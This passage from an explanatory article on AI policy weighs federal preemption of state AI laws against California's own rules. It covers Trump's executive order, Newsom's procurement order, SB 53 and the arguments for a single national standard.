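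- **Funding.** An agency can attach conditions to grants only if Congress has given it room to do so. States can sue if they think it has gone too far.
- **Regulation.** A valid federal rule can override state law, but only on matters that Congress has put under the agency's control. No statute clearly gives a federal agency control over how companies develop frontier models.

The order can have an effect even without a court victory, because a state that expects a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money may weaken or drop a bill. Small states have less money than California to fight the order. Critics of an early draft had warned that it would neuter state regulation.

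Newsom responded by accusing Trump and Sacks of "running a con" in the California Governor's Office's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). On 30 March 2026 he signed his own order to explore stronger standards for the AI that California buys, so that companies selling to the state would have to show responsible policies and meet privacy and security requirements. His office contrasted it with the federal government's weaker contracting standards in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). Washington has a harder time blocking purchasing standards than regulations, because the state is acting as a customer. Trump's order had also exempted state purchasing from the preemption bill it requested.

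### One national rule or fifty

The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. If states define the same risk differently or demand different reports, the developer must satisfy all of them, which is harder for a start-up with fewer lawyers. *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, cited a count of more than 1,500 AI-related bills introduced in 2026. It also criticised SB 1047 as vague enough to invite endless litigation.

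The count of bills overstates the problem, since most never become law and many that do cover narrow subjects such as political deepfakes. A better measure would be the number of state laws that impose conflicting duties on the same developer. That number is small so far for frontier models, partly because New York adopted much of California's approach.

Axios expected companies to treat California's rules as a de facto national standard, as they have before when California acted and Congress did not. If so, companies already have something close to a single rule. But this also supports a different argument for preemption, because people in the other 49 states can't vote for the legislators who write that rule, and Congress is the only legislature elected by voters in every state.

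The strongest argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed a national one, and their defenders can make it while accepting that a good national law would be better than fifty state ones. A moratorium would remove existing protections in return for a promise of later action, and companies free of state rules would have less reason to want a federal law. States can also try different approaches and learn from them, while a mistake in a national law would apply everywhere until Congress corrected it.

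The two sides could agree on a bill that set a strong national standard and preempted only state laws on the same subject. Deciding which state laws would survive is harder. The White House framework of March 2026 called for preempting those that place "undue burdens" on AI development, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' compliance brief, *Federal Preemption vs. California Autonomy*. Depending on who applies it, that phrase could cover almost none of the state laws or almost all of them.

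As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither a moratorium nor a national standard, and SB 53 was still in force. The status of federal court challenges to state AI laws is unconfirmed. The outgoing Congress could still attach preemption to a bill that must pass before January, as Republicans considered doing in 2025. After that, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, so a moratorium without replacement federal rules will have little chance. They are also unlikely to get a strict national law past Trump's veto. California's rules will therefore probably remain the main American law on frontier models for some time, unless a court strikes them down.
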